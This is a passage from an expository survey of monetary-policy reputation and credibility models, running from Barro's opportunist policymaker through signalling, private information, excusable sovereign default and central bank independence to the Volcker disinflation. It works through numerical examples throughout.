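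A country also does better after the fact if its policymaker turns out to be an opportunist. An opportunist is equally happy to inflate in any of the last four years, so suppose it waits until year 10. Until then its record matches a committed policymaker's. In year 10 the committed policymaker delivers zero inflation, with a loss of 45, while the opportunist delivers 10 percent, with a loss of −5. Discounted to year 0, the loss over the whole term is about 78 under a committed policymaker and 59 under an opportunist.

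An opportunist does well only because some of the people who might have held the office are committed, which makes the public more trusting. If everyone knew that the policymaker was an opportunist, the loss over the term would be about 357. If the share of possible policymakers who are committed doubles from 10 to 20 percent, the average loss falls from about 61 to 37. The opportunist's good results are therefore no reason for a country to look for opportunists.

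People can overestimate a committed policymaker's inflation year after year without being irrational. In the policymaker's last four years, they expect 4 or 4.5 percent inflation and get zero every time. An economist who looked only at those years might conclude that they were slow to learn. But among all the governments with a clean record at the start of year 8, 45 percent deliver 10 percent inflation that year. Across all these governments, smaller, more frequent overestimates balance larger, less frequent underestimates, and the average error is zero. Barro compares this to a fixed exchange rate, where traders can rationally expect a devaluation for years.

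These results depend heavily on the last year of the term, and Rogoff doubted that a real policymaker would treat that year as the model requires. If people discover that one head of the Federal Reserve was an opportunist, they will probably think worse of the next one, and a policymaker who cares about public welfare should count that as a cost. The model leaves this cost out, as if each successor were drawn at random from a large pool whose makeup everyone already knew. Rogoff thought that rulers who care only about what they can raise by printing money fit the assumption better, but such rulers rarely serve a single term of fixed length. His criticism weakens the prediction of surprise inflation at the end of the term more than the prediction of zero inflation in the early years.

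### A public that can also hold out

In Backus and Driffill's *Inflation and Reputation*, randomising begins at the same point as in Barro's model, but the public can expect only zero inflation or the full discretionary rate, and in the later years it chooses between them at random. Barro objected that neither value is then expected inflation in the usual sense, because someone who sees a 45 percent chance of 10 percent inflation should expect 4.5 percent and plan for that.

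In the working-paper version, Backus and Driffill (1984) used the model to explain why bringing inflation down so often causes a recession. In their model, people reasonably doubt that the government will go through with the policy. If it does, inflation is lower than people expected and output falls, even if prices are perfectly flexible. The usual explanation relies instead on wages and prices being slow to adjust.

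In another paper from that period, *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime*, Backus and Driffill (1985) study an economy just after a change of policy, when the public does not know what the government will do and the government does not know how the public will react. Both sides use mixed strategies, and each learns about the other by watching its actions. Bringing inflation down now reduces output both because the public doubts the government and because wage-setters refuse to lower their demands. The situation resembles a strike in which neither side knows how long the other can last.

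Whether this second version is realistic depends on how a country sets its wages. Barro considered it unsuitable for an economy of many separate households, since none is large enough to gain by holding out. A single union that bargains for the whole country could gain by doing so. But Barro added that if the private sector can act as one body, it is unclear why employment would be too low, and without that problem the government has little reason to create surprise inflation.

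### A tough policymaker that can prove it

In Barro's model, a committed policymaker cannot speed up the public's learning, because it always delivers zero inflation and an opportunist can always copy that. A policymaker that merely dislikes inflation can still choose a policy that an imitator would find too painful to copy. It therefore matters more than Barro thought whether policymakers differ in their ability to bind themselves or in how much they dislike inflation.

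*Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Vickers, 1986) models a public that does not know which of two kinds of policymaker it faces. A "dry" policymaker cares more about inflation than unemployment, and a "wet" one has the opposite priorities. Both want the public to think they are dry, because people then expect less inflation.

The running cost formula can show how the signal works. Suppose a wet policymaker has b = 10, as before, and a dry one has b = 2. With no reputation to consider, the wet one would choose 10 percent inflation and the dry one 2 percent. There are two years, and in the second each delivers its preferred rate. The public expects 2 percent in the second year if the first has convinced it that the policymaker is dry, and 10 percent otherwise. Passing as dry lowers a wet policymaker's second-year cost from 50 to −30, a gain of 80, or 72.7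 after discounting. A dry policymaker gains 16 from being recognized as dry, or 14.5 after discounting.

A wet policymaker gains more than a dry one from being thought dry, but to imitate a dry one it must move further from the inflation it would otherwise choose, which is 10 percent. If it delivers inflation of π in the first year instead, it loses (10 − π)²/2. When π is about −2.1, which is deflation (falling prices), this loss reaches 72.7 and cancels the gain from being thought dry. A dry policymaker starts from 2 percent, so it loses only about 8.2 from the same deflation, less than the 14.5 it gains. The dry policymaker therefore lets prices fall by about 2 percent in the first year, and the public then knows its type. The wet one delivers 10 percent straight away because it would gain nothing by imitating.

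The results are almost the reverse of Barro's. The public learns the policymaker's type in the first year instead of the last few, and a wet policymaker never pretends to be dry. After that, the dry policymaker can deliver the low inflation it prefers without a recession, because people expect it. But it has to cause a recession in the first year by keeping inflation below what people expect. If the public initially thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the policymaker is dry, it expects almost 9 percent inflation that year, and prices fall instead.

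Rogoff notes that separation of this kind requires that not too many years remain, because a long future makes the disguise more valuable. Rogoff also suggests signals that require less sacrifice, such as a smaller budget deficit or the appointment of conservative central bankers. Driffill, in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, later allowed for a wider range of possible preferences and found that the uncertainty again led to low or zero inflation, as in Barro's model. The analysis also explained why Vickers's very similar model had produced separation. It is also uncertain whether the country is better off when its policymaker reveals its type. Some economists had used Vickers's model to argue that central bankers should keep their aims secret, but D'Amato and Pistoresi, in *La Riservatezza del Banchiere Centrale è un Bene o un Male?*, show that this argument depends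 heavily on how much is lost through separation and on the public's initial beliefs.

### How much rests on the assumed types

Mixed strategies are one of the stranger features of these models, since central banks don't choose inflation at random, but they are the easiest feature to remove. In an appendix, Rogoff replaces the two types with a continuous range of types. A law sets inflation at zero, and each policymaker privately knows how much it would lose by repealing or evading that law. In the running example, this loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 55.6, so one policymaker in ten would lose more than 50, the one-year gain from cheating.

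With these values, Rogoff's equations again give zero inflation for certain up to year 6. In year 7, every policymaker with a cost below about 16 inflates. The cut-off rises to 34, 45 and 50 over the next three years. No policymaker randomises, but the public cannot see the costs, so each breach looks random to them. Expected inflation is 2.8 percent in year 7, then 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9 percent. It rises gently instead of staying flat as in Barro's model, and a good record still does not lower it.

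Rogoff's appendix also shows that the single outcome that makes these models attractive depends partly on assuming that some policymakers cannot break their promise. If even the toughest policymakers face a penalty for inflating but could still choose to do it, and the term is long enough, there may also be a much worse equilibrium in which the public expects every policymaker to inflate at once, and a year of zero inflation does not change its mind. Even a policymaker who faces a high penalty then gives in, because years of restraint that nobody believes in would be worse for them than breaking the law once. If some policymakers never inflated whatever people expected, the public could not keep believing that every policymaker would inflate after seeing zero inflation.

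It is also unclear what inflation rate a committed policymaker should promise. Barro assumed zero, but pointed out that zero may no longer be best when people doubt the promise. In year 10, for example, a committed policymaker that the public believes in with probability 0.55 could bind itself to 4.5 percent inflation. People would expect about 7 percent, inflation would fall short of expectations by less, and the loss for the year would drop from 45 to about 35. Cukierman and Liviatan (1991), in *Optimal accommodation by strong policymakers under incomplete information*, argued for giving way to expectations in this way. However, the advice depends on whose losses count. Averaged over both types of policymaker in that single year, the gains and losses from surprises cancel, and zero is still the best promise.

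In a more recent model, from King, Lu and Pasten's *Policy design with private sector skepticism in the textbook New Keynesian model* (2012), a committed central bank plans its whole path of inflation while the public doubts its commitment. The bank controls inflation imperfectly, and people update their beliefs from the results. In the main case, an uncommitted bank would follow a fixed rule with higher inflation. If the public initially sees at least a 50 percent chance that the bank is committed, the best plan is to cut inflation sharply, often to below zero for a while, and accept a recession to build a reputation. If the public initially sees only a 25 percent chance, a gradual reduction is better, although it still brings a deep recession.

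King and colleagues then changed only the weak bank's behaviour, so that it copies the strong bank's policy and adds some extra inflation instead of following a fixed rule. A gradual reduction in inflation is then best, whatever the public believes at the start. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) helps to explain why. It shows that the public learns a central bank's type at a speed proportional to the square of the gap between the inflation rates that the two types would deliver. If the weak bank follows a fixed rule, a sharp cut by the strong bank widens the gap and speeds up learning. But the gap stays much the same when the weak bank copies the strong one, so a severe cut causes a recession and earns little extra trust. The best policy for a strong bank therefore depends on how the public expects a weak bank to behave.

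When the public doubts a government's commitment, even a prudent government may act like an imprudent one. In *Debt Inflation and Government Reputation* (2024), a prudent government can rebuild its reputation by lowering inflation, but this raises the real interest rate and therefore its debt. If its reputation is already poor, the harm from the extra debt may outweigh the benefit of a better reputation. The government then does best by running inflation and deficits much like those of an imprudent government. This keeps its debt down but gives the public no reason to think better of it.

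All these results depend on the public's initial belief about whether the policymaker is committed, which the models do not explain. Rogoff called this belief a "free parameter" because the economist can choose it and the predictions change with the choice. Ideally it would come from the record of earlier policymakers, but in Barro's model the public begins each term with a belief that does not depend on the past. *Credible Reforms* (2016) also objects that such equilibria require strong assumptions about common knowledge. Everyone must hold the same initial belief, know that everyone else holds it, and know how each type of policymaker would behave. So although people no longer have to agree on how to punish a breach, they must agree on how likely one is before the policymaker acts.

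## What happens when the public cannot tell a broken promise from bad luck or a good excuse?

In the cases so far, anyone could recognize a broken promise, such as when a government promised zero inflation and delivered 10 percent. But a rule with no exceptions can do a lot of harm in an emergency, and if the rule allows exceptions, a dishonest government can break its promise and claim that one applied.

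Barro and Gordon's flexible rule sets inflation at 5 percent in emergencies and −5 percent in quiet years. Suppose that only the government can see which kind of year it is. Obeying the rule in a quiet year gives it a loss of 37.5. If it instead claims an emergency and delivers 5 percent, its loss is −12.5, and nobody can prove that it lied. The public can easily check a promise of zero inflation every year, but a government that makes this promise loses the benefit of flexibility.

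### Punishing an honest central bank

Canzoneri (1985), in *Monetary policy games and the role of private information*, studied a central bank that can justify its actions with a private forecast of the demand for money. When people want to hold more money, the bank can supply it without pushing up prices, so a well-run bank lets the money supply grow faster when it expects demand to rise. In Canzoneri's example, the money supply grows faster than planned. The Federal Reserve says it is meeting higher demand, and its critics say it is trying to raise employment. The critics cannot check the Fed's explanation because only the Fed knows its forecast. If inflation then turns out high, the Fed may have cheated or made an honest mistake.

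*Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* (Oh and Garfinkel, 1990) shows, with a slight variant of the model, that publishing the forecast does not solve the problem. Suppose a law makes the bank set money growth equal to its inflation target plus its announced forecast of money demand. The bank cares equally about inflation and output, and wants output 2 percent above its normal level. If people believed the announcement, the bank would overstate its forecast by one point, creating one point of surprise inflation while appearing to obey the law. People can work this out, so they expect inflation to be 2 points above target, just as they would without the law.

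The public can still judge the bank by results. In Canzoneri's solution, as Rogoff describes it, people expect zero inflation until actual inflation passes a certain threshold. After that, they expect the discretionary rate for one period before trusting the bank again. A bank that aims for higher inflation gains some employment but is more likely to cross the threshold. If the threshold is at the right level, the bank does best by aiming for zero.

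In the running example, suppose the bank misses its aim each year by a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and distrust lasts three years. A threshold of about 1.7 percent then gives the bank just enough reason to aim at zero. Even when it does, bad luck pushes inflation over the threshold in about one trusted year in 24, and the country spends 11 percent of all years at the discretionary rate. If the errors are twice as large, bad luck pushes inflation over the threshold in about one trusted year in eight, and the share of years at the discretionary rate rises to 28 percent.

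In all these cases the bank is innocent, and the public knows this because the bank would not have gained from cheating. People must still withdraw their trust, because a bank that expected to be forgiven for honest errors would have no reason not to cheat. Rogoff did not find this way of forming expectations very plausible. It also makes the coordination problem worse, since millions of people now have to agree on a threshold as well as a punishment, and the best punishment is usually more complicated than a single threshold. But the model does explain how forecast errors that are unrelated from one year to the next can lead to long spells of high inflation.

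Another solution is to fix money growth in advance, which removes the excuse. The bank then cannot respond to its forecasts, so output and inflation vary more. With the preferences used in the announced-forecast example, Oh and Garfinkel's formulas imply that the fixed rule is better than discretion if the predictable part of the swings in money demand has a standard deviation below about 1.4 percentage points. Under a fixed rule, some vague announcements can also be believable, because if the bank can say only that its forecast is in a higher or a lower range, a false statement may shift expectations so far that output overshoots the bank's own target.

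### Why a central bank might want to be hard to read

Canzoneri took the bank's private knowledge as given. Cukierman and Meltzer (1986), in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*, argued that a central bank might deliberately make its policy harder to read. In their model, the weight that the policymaker puts on stimulating the economy drifts over time, and only the policymaker knows its current value. The public sees how fast the money supply grows, but the bank controls that growth imprecisely, so faster growth may mean either that the policymaker's priorities have changed or that the bank missed its target. People learn which it was by watching for longer, and this takes more time when the bank's control is less precise.

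Rogoff gives a one-period example of what the bank gains. Let the bank's loss be half the square of inflation, minus x times surprise inflation, where x is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The bank always delivers inflation equal to x. If people know x in advance, they expect exactly that rate, and the bank's loss is 0 or 2, which averages 1. If they don't know x, they expect 1 percent. When x is 2, inflation is one point higher than people expected, and because the bank values surprise inflation then, its loss falls from 2 to 0. When x is 0, inflation is one point lower than expected, but this does not add to the bank's loss. Its average loss therefore falls from 1 to 0, even though people's forecasts are still right on average.

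A bank that controls the money supply loosely can keep this advantage for longer, because the public learns less about its current priorities from its past conduct. Cukierman and Meltzer proposed this as an explanation for the Federal Reserve's preference for ambiguity in the 1980s. However, the bank in their model pursues political aims, so secrecy that benefits the bank does not necessarily benefit the public. The bank's loss also depends only on the money growth it planned, so control errors do not directly add to that loss. Rogoff adds that obscurity may suit a bank that already has high inflation, but not one that the public trusts to keep inflation low, because random errors would sometimes trigger punishment.

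The two models have different implications for reform. If the bank's private knowledge is unavoidable, those enforcing a law against inflation would have the same difficulty as the public in telling cheating from error. But if the bank chooses to be obscure, a law could require better control or more disclosure.

### Openness about conduct and openness about aims

In *Transparency and Credibility*, Faust and Svensson (2001) built on Cukierman and Meltzer's model and found that the effect of letting the public see more depends on what it sees. If people can tell more accurately what the bank intended, they revise their opinion of it more sharply after each decision. Inflating then damages its reputation more, so the bank inflates less. Faust and Svensson also found that full openness about intentions generally benefits society, but often not the bank.

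Openness about the bank's goals has the opposite effect. If people can observe the goals directly, they learn nothing new from this year's inflation about what the bank will want next year. Inflating then no longer harms the bank's reputation, which leads to the worst equilibrium in the model.

Frankel and Kartik (2015), in *What Kind of Transparency?*, obtained a similar result in a one-period model simple enough to solve by hand. People observe the bank's policy, such as its rate of money growth, before they form their expectations. But they cannot see the bank's inflation target, or a shock that affects how much inflation the policy will produce. A looser policy might be a response to the shock, in which case expected inflation should stay the same. It might also mean that the bank now tolerates more inflation. In the notation of the running example, with a = 1, inflation exceeds the bank's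 target by

b × V(shock) / [V(shock) + V(target)],

where V is the variance that measures the public's uncertainty about each.

With b at 10 and equal uncertainty about the bank's target and the shock, excess inflation is 5 percentage points. If the bank publishes its target, people attribute every loosening to the shock and don't change their expectations. The bank then has less reason to avoid surprises, and the excess rises to 10 points. If the bank instead publishes what it knows about the shock, people can work out exactly how much inflation is coming, so the bank cannot surprise them and the excess is zero. Average output is the same in every case. Hiding the policy itself increases the excess because it has the same effect as more uncertainty about the shock.

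This last result contradicts Cukierman and Meltzer, who found that obscure policy could be useful. Frankel and Kartik attribute the difference to when the bank values surprises. Cukierman and Meltzer's bank can save its surprises for the times it values them most. In Frankel and Kartik's main model, the bank values them equally at all times, so being able to create them only raises inflation. Openness about the bank's conduct also has no effect in that model if people already know its aims. This may partly explain why showing forecasters the central banker's past choices did not reduce inflation in Duffy and Heinemann's experiment.

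The case against publishing a target is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Frankel and Kartik defend vagueness only as a partial remedy for a bank that cannot commit itself. When they assume that the bank wants to keep output close to a particular level, uncertainty about the inflation target also makes output and inflation less stable. Some vagueness can still help in that case, but only if the temptation to surprise people is large enough compared with the uncertainty about shocks. They suggested that the European Central Bank might have benefited from the imprecision of its aim of inflation "below, but close to, 2%".

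### Excusable default

Lenders face the same problem when a government fails to repay. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Grossman and Van Huyck (1988) observed that governments had usually defaulted in recognizably bad times, had usually still paid part of what they owed, and could usually borrow again soon afterwards. Since lenders did not seem to be punishing a breach, Grossman and Van Huyck concluded that they had never expected full payment in bad times and had set the terms of the loan accordingly.

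Suppose a country borrows $100 million, and lenders want $105 million back on average. Four years in five are good and one is bad.

| $ million | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 200 | 110 |
| Fixed repayment | 105 | 105 |
| Income left | 95 | 5 |
| State-dependent repayment | 120 | 45 |
| Income left | 80 | 65 |

Both arrangements pay lenders $105 million on average, since 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 45 = 105. The bond may promise $120 million every year, but both sides understand that the country will pay only $45 million in a bad year. Grossman and Van Huyck call this shortfall an excusable default, and it doesn't harm the country's reputation. If the country pays only $45 million in a good year, it has repudiated the debt and loses its reputation. In their equilibrium, governments sometimes default in bad years but never repudiate their debts.

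Insurance of this kind makes repayment in good years more tempting to avoid. The country must then hand over $120 million instead of $105 million, and it will do so only if a good reputation is worth at least that much. If future access to loans is worth only $110 million, lenders cannot count on more than that in a good year, and must ask for $85 million in a bad one to get the same average. The country then has $25 million left in a bad year instead of $65 million. If access is worth less than $105 million, lenders will not provide the full loan on any terms. Grossman and Van Huyck found that such limits are more likely if the government is impatient, if it is not very averse to risk, or if its investments earn little. (Whether losing access to loans would deter a government from defaulting without an excuse is the question that Bulow and Rogoff later raised.)

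The arrangement works only if lenders can tell a bad year from a good one. If they had to take the government's word for it, the government could claim a bad year every time and save $75 million in each good one. Lenders would receive $45 million every year, so they would not make the loan. It therefore matters that past defaults came in bad times that lenders could recognize for themselves.

### Hidden needs as an alibi

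When citizens cannot check an excuse, how much it helps a dishonest government depends on how much an honest one might need. In *The Fiscal Alibi*, an honest government collects exactly what it needs for a public service, an amount only the government knows. A dishonest government needs nothing, and chooses between open confiscation and a levy that looks like one an honest government would collect.

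In one numerical example, half of all governments are honest, and output would be 1 if citizens did not fear confiscation. The amount an honest government needs is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.35. Citizens are 99 percent sure that the government is honest after a levy of 0.15, but only 59 percent sure after a levy of 0.35. Even 59 percent is higher than the 50 percent they started with, because 71 percent of opportunists confiscate everything instead.

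If honest governments' needs instead range from 0.05 to 0.45, with the same average of 0.25, large levies become easier to excuse, and the share of opportunists that hide behind an ordinary levy rises from 29 to 33 percent. The total an opportunist can expect to take across the model's two periods rises by about 3 percent. More variation in needs helps opportunists only if it includes levies large enough to be worth imitating. The added variation is not clearly bad for citizens in the short run, because outright confiscation becomes less common and citizens produce more.

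In this model, auditing the government does harm as well as good, even if audits are free. An opportunist that expects an audit to expose it has less reason to protect its reputation, so it takes more now. Citizens gain later, when they know which type of government they face and can decide how much to work. In the example with needs between 0.05 and 0.45, the immediate harm outweighs the later gain, so the best policy is no audits. In another example, where 70 percent of governments are honest and the future counts as much as the present, the best policy is to audit about 30 percent of levies if audits are free. These results assume that an audit only reveals the truth. The model leaves out the deterrent effect of recovering the stolen money or imposing a fine.

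### A doubt that the central bank shares

In all these models somebody knows the truth, but *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* describes a doubt that nobody can resolve. When a shock such as a jump in energy prices pushes inflation above target, the best policy is usually to tolerate part of the overshoot, because removing all of it would reduce output too much. How much to tolerate depends on how large the shock is, how long it will last, and how strongly inflation responds to economic activity, all of which the central bank can only estimate. If its estimates are wrong, its effective target drifts away from the announced one without its knowledge. Inflation above target may therefore reflect the right amount of tolerance or an unintended drift, and neither the public nor the bank can tell which.

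This doubt differs from the one in Cukierman and Meltzer's model, where people can eventually tell a change in priorities from a control error because only the change lasts. It also differs from doubt about a bank's type, meaning whether the bank is committed. If people are 90 percent sure that a bank is committed, and an uncommitted bank would deliver 4 points more inflation, their doubt adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 4², or 1.44 squared percentage points, to the variance of their inflation forecast. At 99 percent, it adds only 0.16. A bank can therefore remove most of this uncertainty by earning a reputation, but however good its record, people still could not tell whether an overshoot is tolerance or drift, and publishing everything the bank knows would not help them.

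That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that a drift could follow any path that sensible tolerance could. If people knew, for example, that drifts usually outlast energy shocks, they could learn something by waiting.

In the model, the doubt makes inflation harder to forecast, but only when inflation is above target. Some people respond to a suspected drift by changing their prices, wages and contracts, and nobody can predict how many will. The evidence comes from a quarterly ECB survey of about 40 forecasters, who estimate how likely various inflation rates are for the year ahead. Across 109 rounds between 1999 and 2026, the average variance of their forecasts hardly depended on expected inflation when it was below 2 percent. Above 2 percent, the variance rose by 0.86 squared percentage points for each additional point of expected inflation. The typical standard deviation was about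 0.6 points for forecasters who expected 2 percent inflation and about 1.1 points for those who expected 3 percent.

When the starting point of the rise is estimated rather than set in advance, it is 1.9 percent, close to the ECB's announced aim. Uncertainty about inflation five years ahead rose less than a quarter as steeply. If people doubted the bank's willingness to fight inflation, this longer-term uncertainty should have risen more steeply instead, since an unwilling bank could leave inflation high for years.

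Doubt about the central bank seems to have mattered in the United States in the past. From 1968 to 1991, when forecasters expected inflation between 2 and 4.5 percent, the variance of their forecasts rose by 0.49 squared percentage points for each extra point of expected inflation. From 1992 to 2026, it rose by only 0.11. The link weakened long before the Federal Reserve announced a numerical target in 2012, which fits the view that the public had come to trust the Fed. After 2012, forecasts of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, are slightly more uncertain when expected inflation is above 2 percent. But these data do not test the theory, because a break in 2014, 2016, 2018 or 2021 fits them as well as one in 2012.

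The euro-area evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests. Much of it comes from 2022 and 2023, when many forecasters put a large probability on the survey's highest, open-ended range, so the measured variance for those years is only approximate. Below 2 percent, larger shortfalls went with more uncertainty before 2017 and less afterwards, and the two relationships cancel out over the whole period. Uncertainty about the reason for an overshoot should also persist after the bank acts. In financial markets, it showed no sign of fading after the ECB began raising interest rates in July 2022, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the effect halved.

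Forecasters may also be less certain when inflation is high for other reasons. Shocks may be more variable then, or firms may pass them on to customers faster. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* does not separate these effects from doubt about why inflation overshot the target. The strongest evidence for that doubt is that uncertainty starts to rise near the announced target, where shocks have no obvious reason to become more variable. But the survey would look the same if the other effects happened to begin near 2 percent.

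## Did central banks achieve low inflation through reputation or through institutions?

Consumer prices rose by more than 13 percent in the United States in 1980 and by 18 percent in Britain. By the late 1990s, inflation in both countries was around 2 percent. Reputation models would explain the fall by the record of controlling inflation that central banks built up in those years. But many governments also rewrote their central bank laws or adopted a public inflation target. Because reputation and institutions usually changed together, the most useful evidence comes from the few cases where only one of them changed.

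### Taking the decision away from the government

One remedy is to write an inflation rule into the constitution. Rogoff objects in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* that nobody can foresee every emergency, and that a vague exception for emergencies invites abuse. He had already proposed a compromise in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), in which the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does and leaves that person free to set policy.

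Barro and Gordon's example with emergencies illustrates the tradeoff in appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A point of surprise inflation is worth 5 in quiet years and 15 in emergencies, so a banker who shares the public's tastes delivers 5 percent inflation in quiet years and 15 percent in emergencies. A banker who thinks inflation is five times as harmful delivers 1 percent and 3 percent. Inflation is lower in both cases, but it also rises less in emergencies, when surprise inflation is worth more.

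| Banker's dislike of inflation, relative to the public's | Inflation in quiet years | Inflation in emergencies | Expected inflation | Average cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 | 15 | 10 | 37.5 |
| 2 times | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 5 times | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2.5 |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.9 |
| Cares about nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tougher banker lowers average inflation but also does less in an emergency, when surprise inflation is most valuable. In this example, the public does best with a banker five times as averse to inflation as it is. Rogoff's general result is that the best banker is tougher than the public but still willing to respond to shocks. Even the best banker in this example does much worse than the best rule under commitment, which sets inflation at −5 percent in quiet years and 5 percent in emergencies, at an average cost of −12.5.

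*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh 1995) showed that a performance contract could in principle close that gap. Suppose the banker shares the public's tastes but pays a fine, worth 10 on the same scale, for each point of inflation. Inflation is then 10 points lower in both kinds of year, which matches the best rule. The banker still responds to emergencies because the fine per point never changes. New Zealand came closest to trying this. Under a 1989 law, its central bank governor agreed an inflation target with the finance minister and could lose the job for missing it. The governor kept the job when inflation went above the 2 percent ceiling in the mid-1990s.

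Most countries with an inflation target attach no such penalty to it. In the running example, a bank that treats 2 percent as the ideal rate but is as tempted as before to inflate delivers 7 percent inflation in quiet years and 17 percent in emergencies. *Optimal Inflation Targets, "Conservative" Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson 1997) showed that a low enough target could have the same effect as Walsh's fine. In the example, that target would have to be −10 percent, and the bank would overshoot it by 10 points in an average year. Real targets of around 2 percent must therefore work differently, if they work at all. They give millions of people the same standard for judging the bank. Barro and Gordon's model depended on such a standard but could not provide one. Rogoff adds that the rule has to be simple, so that the public can tell when the bank has broken it.

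A currency peg is simpler still. The government promises to exchange its money for a foreign currency at a fixed rate, so its inflation stays close to the other country's, and everyone notices a devaluation on the day it happens. A currency board adds a law that allows the central bank to issue money only against foreign reserves. Either way, the country can no longer adjust its monetary policy to its own needs. Argentina adopted a currency board in 1991, and inflation fell from more than 2,000 percent in 1990 to about 4 percent in 1994. After years of recession, the government abandoned it in January 2002, and the peso lost about 70 percent of its value within months.

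Delegation and performance contracts both require some legal independence, so that the government cannot overrule the bank at will. Independence can also strengthen reputation. Rogoff suggests giving central bankers long terms so that they care more about future distrust. In Barro and Gordon's game, this makes a promise of lower inflation enforceable.

### Can the government take the power back?

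One objection to delegation is that the government can revoke it. Once wages and bond prices have been set in the belief that the tough banker will stay in charge, the government would like to inflate. If it can dismiss the banker then, the appointment changes nothing. Rogoff takes seriously the view that an independent central bank is in that case a "mere veil" for the government. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, similarly argued that contracts need somebody to collect the fine, which the government has no wish to do after a successful inflation surprise.

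A government can revoke a law that commits it to low inflation, but doing so takes time. In the United States, changing a law requires committee hearings, debate and votes. The delay only has to outlast existing contracts. If wages are fixed for a year and changing the law takes eighteen months, workers can renegotiate before the inflation arrives, so the government cannot surprise them. Rogoff points out that delay also requires disagreement, since nobody in a unanimous legislature would be willing to stall. Surprise inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors, so there is usually somebody willing to stall.

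Canzoneri raised a different problem, that the public can never be certain how much a central banker dislikes inflation. Rogoff answers that certainty isn't necessary, as long as the government can choose from a group in which tough bankers are more common. A banker's career, friends and past statements all give some indication of how tough they are.

Delegation is still not a perfect commitment. Rogoff concedes that every rule, even a constitution, may ultimately depend on reputation, because fear of the consequences is what stops people from discarding it. A law can still help, because a government that ignores a central bank statute risks its reputation for respecting other laws as well as its reputation for low inflation.

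### Comparing countries

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. They scored each central bank's independence using features such as who appointed its leaders and whether it had to finance government deficits. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and average inflation of about 3 percent. New Zealand and Spain had the least independent banks and average inflation of about 8 percent. Independence had no clear relationship with average growth, average unemployment or the variability of growth. The result for variability is some evidence against Rogoff's trade-off, in which tough bankers stabilise output less well. The most likely explanations are that the effect is small or that less independent banks created instability of their own.

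Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, studied up to 72 countries and found that central banks' legal independence was associated with low inflation only in the industrial ones. In poorer countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors lost their jobs more often. Governor turnover is a closer measure of real independence than the law is, although governors can also lose their jobs because inflation is high.

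The main dispute is over whether making a central bank legally independent causes low inflation. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Posen argued that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation get both an independent central bank and low inflation, and that the law itself adds little. Campillo and Miron, in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), found almost no role for independence after allowing for other differences, such as openness to trade. Later work has supported the correlation. In *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), Baretti, Collodel and Zacché review the literature and report that legal independence is associated with lower and steadier inflation in both advanced and developing economies. But a country that dislikes inflation may well be more likely to make its central bank independent, so a correlation across countries cannot show how much the law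 contributed.

If independence made central banks' promises more believable, people would lower their wage demands sooner, and bringing inflation down should do less damage to the economy. Posen tested this on a group of rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998) and found no such benefit. Even Germany's highly respected Bundesbank needed recessions to reduce inflation. This counts against the idea that a law granting independence is enough to make people believe a bank's promises, though independent banks may still be more willing to accept the damage.

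Britain offers a cleaner comparison over time. It had an inflation target from 1992, but the finance minister set interest rates until May 1997, when a new government unexpectedly gave that power to the Bank of England. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, used bond prices to measure the compensation investors wanted for inflation many years ahead. This compensation moved with economic news before independence, as if investors doubted where inflation would settle, but not afterward. The Bank had no record of setting rates alone, so the change is hard to attribute to an existing reputation. This is the best evidence that an institutional change can quickly make people believe a promise of low inflation, but it comes from one country whose inflation was already low.

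### The Volcker disinflation

The United States is almost the reverse case. When Paul Volcker became chair of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, inflation was close to 12 percent. Under him, the Fed had roughly the same legal independence as in the 1970s, so the law cannot explain why inflation rose in one decade and fell in the next.

Volcker tightened policy that October, but the first attempt failed. When a recession began in early 1980, the Fed allowed its main interest rate to fall by about half in three months, while inflation was still in double digits. The Fed then tightened again. The rate averaged more than 19 percent in mid-1981, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent in late 1982. Inflation averaged 3.2 percent in 1983.

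Economists measure the cost of such an episode by the output lost for each point of inflation removed. *What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?* (Ball, 1994) put it at 1.8 percent of a year's output, or about 16 percent for the whole disinflation. The loss per point was far below the forecasts collected in *Efficient Disinflationary Policies* (Okun, 1978), which ranged from 6 to 18 percent and averaged 10. *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (Sargent, 1982) had argued from the hyperinflations of the 1920s that a believable change of policy could end inflation with very little lost output.

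The result lies between the two, as one would expect if the public partly believed the Fed. *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation* (Goodfriend and King, 2005) attributes the recession mainly to the public's doubts, which place the same burden on a policymaker in Barro's model. But the recession alone doesn't prove this explanation, because wages fixed in contracts before the policy changed would have caused some unemployment even if everyone had trusted Volcker completely.

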